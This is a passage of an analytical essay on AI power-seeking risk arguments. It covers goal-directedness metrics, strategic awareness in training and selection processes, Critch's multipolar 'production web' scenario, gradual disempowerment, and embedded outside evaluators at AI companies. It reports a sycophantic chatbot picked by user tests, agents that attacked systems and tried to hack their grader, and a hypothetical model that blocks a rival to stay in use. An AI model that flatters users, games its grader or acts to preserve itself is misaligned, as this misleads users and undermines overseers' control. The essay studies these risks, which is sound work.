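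MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea by comparing how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal with how well one can predict them by guessing at random. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can see where the cheese is and never slips. It scores 0.69 if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and zero if it moves at random. By the same formula, a chatbot that chooses flattery over plain speech 80% of the time would score 0.19 for retention. It would still score 0.19 after flattery began to drive people away, because reliably failing at a goal scores the same as reliably achieving it. They mention a variant that would make the score negative. They also acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well in some circumstances and badly in others, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help separate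 true goals from spurious ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, partly because many goals fit the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A company's training and selection loop might likewise be selecting for visits the next day, visits two weeks later or longer conversations. An experiment can separate two such goals by making them conflict, but only if someone has thought of both. This is a limitation, but it seems a weaker reason for scepticism when the metric is written in the company's own code.

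### Adapting without a model

The chatbot example shows which part of a system adapts, but a system can adapt to a change without representing it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains when adapting does require a representation. A system can adapt by retraining in the changed environment or by applying what it already knows. The paper's theorem covers the second, harder case, in which an agent learns what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions. If the agent still performs nearly as well as possible across a large enough range of changes, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer it comes to the best possible performance, the more accurate that model must be.

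Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment with random decisions on patients, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The company's A/B testing loop does not need a model of what people like, because it tests both versions of the chatbot on real users. Each time tastes change, the new figures reflect the change, so the loop could adapt to many such changes.

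The model that reads about its users' tastes is more like the doctor. If it responded well to hundreds of different statements about how people would react, that would be good evidence that it had a model of people. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, whereas a chatbot can change its users. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that do affect their environment. It shows that such an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model if it is competent at a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, including ones that take several steps. That result assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, but no chatbot can fully observe its users.

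Strategic awareness requires a model of what power would bring, so an experimenter using a causal test to find evidence of it would have to vary the consequences of having power and see whether the system responded appropriately without retraining. The company's loop fails the first such test because it keeps selecting for flattery after retention stops bringing influence. A model that stops flattering when it learns that people dislike flattery has responded to a fact about its users, which it could do without representing power at all.

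## Whether risk arguments should call the whole process aware

An A/B test has no model of what power brings, but the company that runs it employs people who have one. Someone could therefore argue that the process is strategically aware if those people count as part of it. Strategic awareness combines a model of power with planning, and the two need not be in the same brain or program. Carlsmith leaves room for planners made of many parts that do not plan, and he asks how much strategic awareness specialised systems might have in combination.

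### What a group can know

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A company can have all three. Its forecasts and accounts represent its situation, its targets motivate it, and its procedures turn both into decisions.

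List and Pettit also argue that a group's views are not simply the views of most of its members. Suppose three managers agree that their company should release a model only if it is safe and popular.

| | Is it safe? | Is it popular? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

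Each manager is consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. If the managers vote on the first two questions and the company draws its conclusion from the results, it will release a model that two of the three would hold back. A company can therefore hold a view that most of the people deciding for it reject.

List took the idea further in a 2021 article, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks companies and AI systems raise similar questions about responsibility and regulation, because both are non-human, pursue goals and can affect people's lives on a large scale. He treats them as two separate kinds of agent, so his comparison gives no reason to count a company and its product as a single agent. Still, if a company can be an agent without a brain of its own, it is hard to see why an arrangement of staff, training code and user tests could never be one.

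In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a clearer case of knowledge spread over people and equipment. He studied how a US Navy crew tracked their ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. No one produced the position alone, and the instruments and the chart did part of the calculation.

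As the ship was entering a harbour, its gyrocompass failed, and the crew had to work out each bearing by adding several numbers. They made many mistakes at first. Over the next few dozen bearings, two of the sailors made small adjustments to each other's work and arrived at an efficient way to divide the sums. Hutchins found that they were using it before either of them understood it as a method. So a group can know where its ship is when no member could have worked it out alone, and can also find a good procedure that nobody planned.

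### Why the loops at an AI company usually fall short

Knowledge scattered around an organisation becomes the organisation's knowledge only if something collects it and acts on it. On the ship, the chart brings together what the crew knows, and the officers steer by it. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's April 2025 update was the set of test results that led managers to release HH. Those results covered ratings and return visits, but not what people's dependence on the model would allow the model or the company to do. Some staff surely understood what that dependence would allow, but there is no evidence that their understanding guided the choice.

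Even an executive who did act on it would probably be thinking about the company's power rather than the model's. Suppose she chooses return visits as the measure because she knows that a hundred million dependent users would give the company political influence. The process then contains real strategic awareness, but she is using it for the company. The model's interests, if it has any, may conflict with the company's, for example when the company wants to retire it.

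Calling the whole process aware changes what the risk argument is about. Carlsmith counts companies and nations that consist largely of people as "human" agents, adding that this does not make them harmless. If the company is the aware party, the danger is that some people use AI to gain power over others. That danger is serious, but it differs from the argument's conclusion that nearly all of humanity loses power to AI systems, because people who use AI to seize power do not lose it.

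The argument for calling the process aware is also too broad, because it applies to any large market. Share prices often rise when a company gains a monopoly. The rise reflects the judgement of many investors who understand what a monopoly is worth, and it draws more money to the company. A stock market therefore collects information about one kind of power and directs resources accordingly, which is more than most A/B tests do. If we accept that stock markets are strategically aware, the term becomes too broad to identify a special danger. Carlsmith mentions a similar problem with agency, where forest fires meet many proposed definitions because they so reliably bring about one kind of outcome.

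The comparison with a market works less well for a company with a single leadership and a written plan. If its leaders set out to build a model that would make itself hard to remove, and chose the training data and tests to achieve this, the whole process would meet Carlsmith's definition about as well as a ship's crew can be said to know the ship's position. So a process can be aware in this sense, but the ordinary loops of training, testing and release are not, at least as far as the AI system's own power is concerned. Okasha's distinction also matters here, because a process can produce agents without being an agent itself.

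### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch explains how competition could lead to disaster without treating competition as an agent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result even if someone disturbs them, and no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still ends up in the same place.

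Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Several firms sell software that can do managers' jobs. Companies that let it make most of their decisions act faster and overtake those that do not. These companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and robotics, until they need no supplies from anyone else. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily show a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims do not include human survival, they rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

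Critch then changes the details. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind. The ending stays the same, so he attributes it to competitive pressure to produce, which works as a control loop by removing slower producers in whatever order they appear. He makes the same point with two countries that deter each other by threatening annihilation. A false alarm can start a war whether a computer or a misinformed human team launches the attack.

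Critch thinks that explanations in terms of individual agents and of competitive pressure are compatible, just as a biologist and a chemist can both describe a human body correctly. The first kind of explanation suggests giving every system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and the second suggests reducing the pressure itself. Reducing the pressure is sometimes easier, just as it can be easier to change a whole group's plan than to persuade one walker to go elsewhere. But Critch advises against treating the pressure as an agent, because he expects this to cause more confusion than it is worth. His argument therefore supports attention to the process but counts against calling it aware.

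### Would aligned systems let this happen?

Paul Christiano objected that the story depends on misaligned systems. Competition forces companies to produce efficiently, but it does not determine what they do with the proceeds. An automated chief executive that was aligned with its shareholders could invest as much as its rivals and still pay out the returns when people needed them. If oxygen was running short, it would warn the board early and put as much effort into securing oxygen as into building factories. A system that did none of this would have the wrong objectives, so the failure would still lie in the system.

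Critch's original story gives Christiano some support. It describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that earlier training had tuned for productive business practices. This is misalignment in the individual systems, of a kind that selection without understanding could produce.

In reply, Critch described how the web could arise with well-aligned systems. At first, the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board to check its decisions. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and orders the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every company's board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree to do so. Critch calls this a bargaining failure and thinks more research on bargaining would help more than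 further work on aligning single systems. He would reconsider if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want.

Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. A system that preserves 99.99% of what people want at each step seems very good, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Small departures can therefore matter, though the calculation assumes that they all compound and that nobody corrects them. If the board corrected them after every hundred decisions, the loss would never exceed about 1%, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.99. The important part of the story in Critch's reply is therefore that the boards give up their check-ins.

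Much of the disagreement is about how much a company's growth slows if it keeps serving people. Suppose a company that reinvests everything grows by 10% a year, and a rival spends a hundredth of its returns on people and so grows by 9.9%. After 50 years the rival is only about 4% smaller. This is close to Christiano's view that preserving human values reduces efficiency very little. But if consulting people cuts the rival's growth to 5%, after the same 50 years it is less than a tenth of the first company's size. Critch accepts that supporting people is a tiny burden in the long run, and expects the damage to come early, when speed matters most.

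Critch seems right that aligned systems could still take part in a harmful race, and Christiano seems right that they would make the race much easier to stop, since each could explain the danger and help negotiate. In Critch's revised story, the boards understand the control they are giving up but lack a way to act together on what they all know. Calling the process aware would make this explanation worse.

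### A risk argument with no aware system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a general argument of this kind. The argument does not assume that an AI system plans to take power or that a process understands power.

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not work without them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
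2. AI systems become cheaper or better than people in these roles, and competition gives each institution a reason to use them.
3. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. A loss of influence in one area weakens people in others. Companies with few workers, for example, can use their wealth to shape laws.
5. People end up with too little influence to reverse the change.

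Governments funded by oil revenue offer a partial precedent for the third step. They depend less on taxes, and many are less accountable to their citizens. Norway, however, has a great deal of oil and a very accountable government, because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. The precedent therefore supports only a tendency, and it suggests that the order of events matters.

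In this argument, institutions select AI systems for being cheap and good at their work. In Sober's terms, this is selection *of* whatever gives the systems influence, but it need not be selection *for* it. Christiano's objection also applies here, since people with loyal and capable AI advisers could see the trend and organise against it. The argument is strongest where each country or company would lose by holding back alone, and weakest where existing laws keep ownership and votes in human hands.

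### Three ways to write the premise

Carlsmith's argument moves from a system's bad objective to power-seeking through the system's understanding of power. There are three candidates for the premise that makes this connection:

- **The system version.** The AI system is strategically aware, as in Carlsmith's original.
- **The process version.** The process that trains and selects the system is strategically aware.
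- **The selection version.** Training or later selection favoured the system for behaviour that gains or keeps power, whether or not anything represented power.

The calendar assistant from the discussion of gradient descent can serve as a test. Training gave it the habit of asking for a user's whole calendar, and its weights are now frozen. In a familiar setting, it books meetings. In a new setting, the office also lets it decide which other programs may see people's files, and announces a trial of a rival assistant. In a third case, a different model that makes plans runs the office, and it works out that it can stay in use by keeping the rival away from the calendars.

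| | Frozen assistant, familiar setting | Same assistant, new setting | Model that plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Does not apply, so the growing access goes unexplained | Does not apply | Predicts a search for power wherever power would help |
| Process version | Explains the habit only if someone planned it | Gives no reason to expect new power-seeking before retraining | Puts the understanding in the wrong place |
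| Selection version | Predicts the habit | Predicts power-seeking only if the habit carries over | Misses plans that selection never favoured |

The risk argument remains valid if it requires the AI system itself to be strategically aware, but then it doesn't cover systems that gain influence they don't understand. This omission may matter less as models improve, because varied training tends to favour models that understand their circumstances.

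The process version of the argument has a gap, because a company can understand power without producing a model that seeks it. The argument also needs the premise that the process uses its understanding to make this particular system gain power. This could be true if an older model chose training examples for its successor with that purpose. Even then, the successor's frozen weights would contain only what the older model had managed to put there. In a setting the older model had not foreseen, its understanding would not help the successor unless the two could communicate.

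The selection version handles the familiar setting best, but in the new setting its prediction depends on exactly what the assistant learned. A broad habit of taking every permission offered might lead it to collect control over files, while a narrow habit of asking for calendars would not. Neither habit would make it obstruct the rival, because nothing in its training resembled a rival. To predict a catastrophe, the argument therefore needs two more premises: that habits learned on small amounts of power extend to very large amounts, and that the gains of many systems add up without people noticing and responding. Carlsmith points out that one can leave out agency and just talk about AI systems that cause catastrophes, but then one still has to explain why anyone should expect them to.

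Weakening a premise in a risk argument makes it more likely to be true, but usually makes the next step less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the powerful systems a company might build would be strategically aware, and that an aware system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster while an unaware one has a 1% chance. The overall chance is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%. Counting only the aware systems gives 4%, which is slightly too low. Dropping the awareness premise but applying the 10% to every system gives 10%, more than double the overall chance.

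It is most accurate to reserve the system version for models that plan, and to treat the selection version as a separate argument with its own premises about generalisation and scale. Gradual disempowerment should be kept separate from both. The process version is worth using only where someone can identify the part of the process that has a model of power and show how that part uses it. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues helps to find where the adapting happens, but it cannot by itself show that anything there has or uses a model of power.

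### Who answers for a result that nobody planned

A company can be responsible for what its training process produces even if nobody in the company intended it and nothing in the process understood it. List and Pettit consider an agent responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the available evidence, and has enough control to act on its judgement. OpenAI met these conditions when it released HH, because it knew of its testers' doubts and could have kept the older version.

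Stock markets and competitive pressure do not meet the conditions. Calling them aware might suggest that they share the blame, although no one can hold them accountable. It could also give a company an excuse, since "the process wanted it" makes the company's decision sound like someone else's.

A company that did not know its measure rewarded flattery may have been careless, but it has less excuse if it finds out and keeps the measure, because it has then chosen the result. Where competition leaves a company little choice, as in Critch's story of the boards, it is largely responsible for whether it supports or obstructs an agreement that would also bind its competitors.

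In his 2021 article, List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or some person or organisation has accepted liability for them. Only the second option is realistic for a system that has useful habits but doesn't understand them.

### How far outside evaluators can examine the process

If selection can give a model a harmful habit that nobody understands, overseers need to examine more than the finished model. They also need to know what each reward and product metric measures, how long after an action the measurement is taken, and how often developers changed the training before the model passed a safety test. They should know who decided on the release and which warnings those people set aside. In April 2025, an overseer with this remit would have found both excellent figures for HH and a chat channel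 in which staff discussed its sycophancy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". One reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself.

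METR had already taken a step in this direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in preset categories, and it decides what falls into them.

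The first results, from November, show both the value and the limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR was thus checking Anthropic's judgement as well as its models. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

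OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Between them, they cover a fair amount of the training process:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. One of the four questions in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
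- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to find out how well they capture deception, manipulation and cheating on rewards.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

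Apollo Research asks what training rewards before asking what the model intends, which is almost exactly the question that the selection version raises. Transluce's review is relevant to the risk that developers have merely adjusted a model until it does well on their tests, and the review matters more than another run of the same tests would.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges, though, that the access is narrower than an employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. The evaluators may report any refusal to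 confirm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people. The lack of access to internal messages is a serious gap for anyone trying to understand a release decision like the one about HH.

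Product decisions are a larger gap. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That focus does not include A/B tests on ChatGPT's users or the measures that decide their outcomes, even though these contributed to the release of HH. An evaluator could examine them without access to secret algorithms. The company would need to disclose which versions it compared, what it measured, for how long, and why it chose the winner.

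Evaluators inside one company also cannot do much about competition between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would combine embedded evaluators with limits on how fast companies may let AI improve itself. Those limits would act on the competition directly. He also thinks competition can favour safety. He writes that when people who choose to work at Anthropic tell its rivals that a particular safety practice persuaded them, the rivals soon take an interest in it. Critch likewise accepts that some processes of this kind protect people. But job candidates can reward only the practices they know about, and they seldom learn which metric decided a release.
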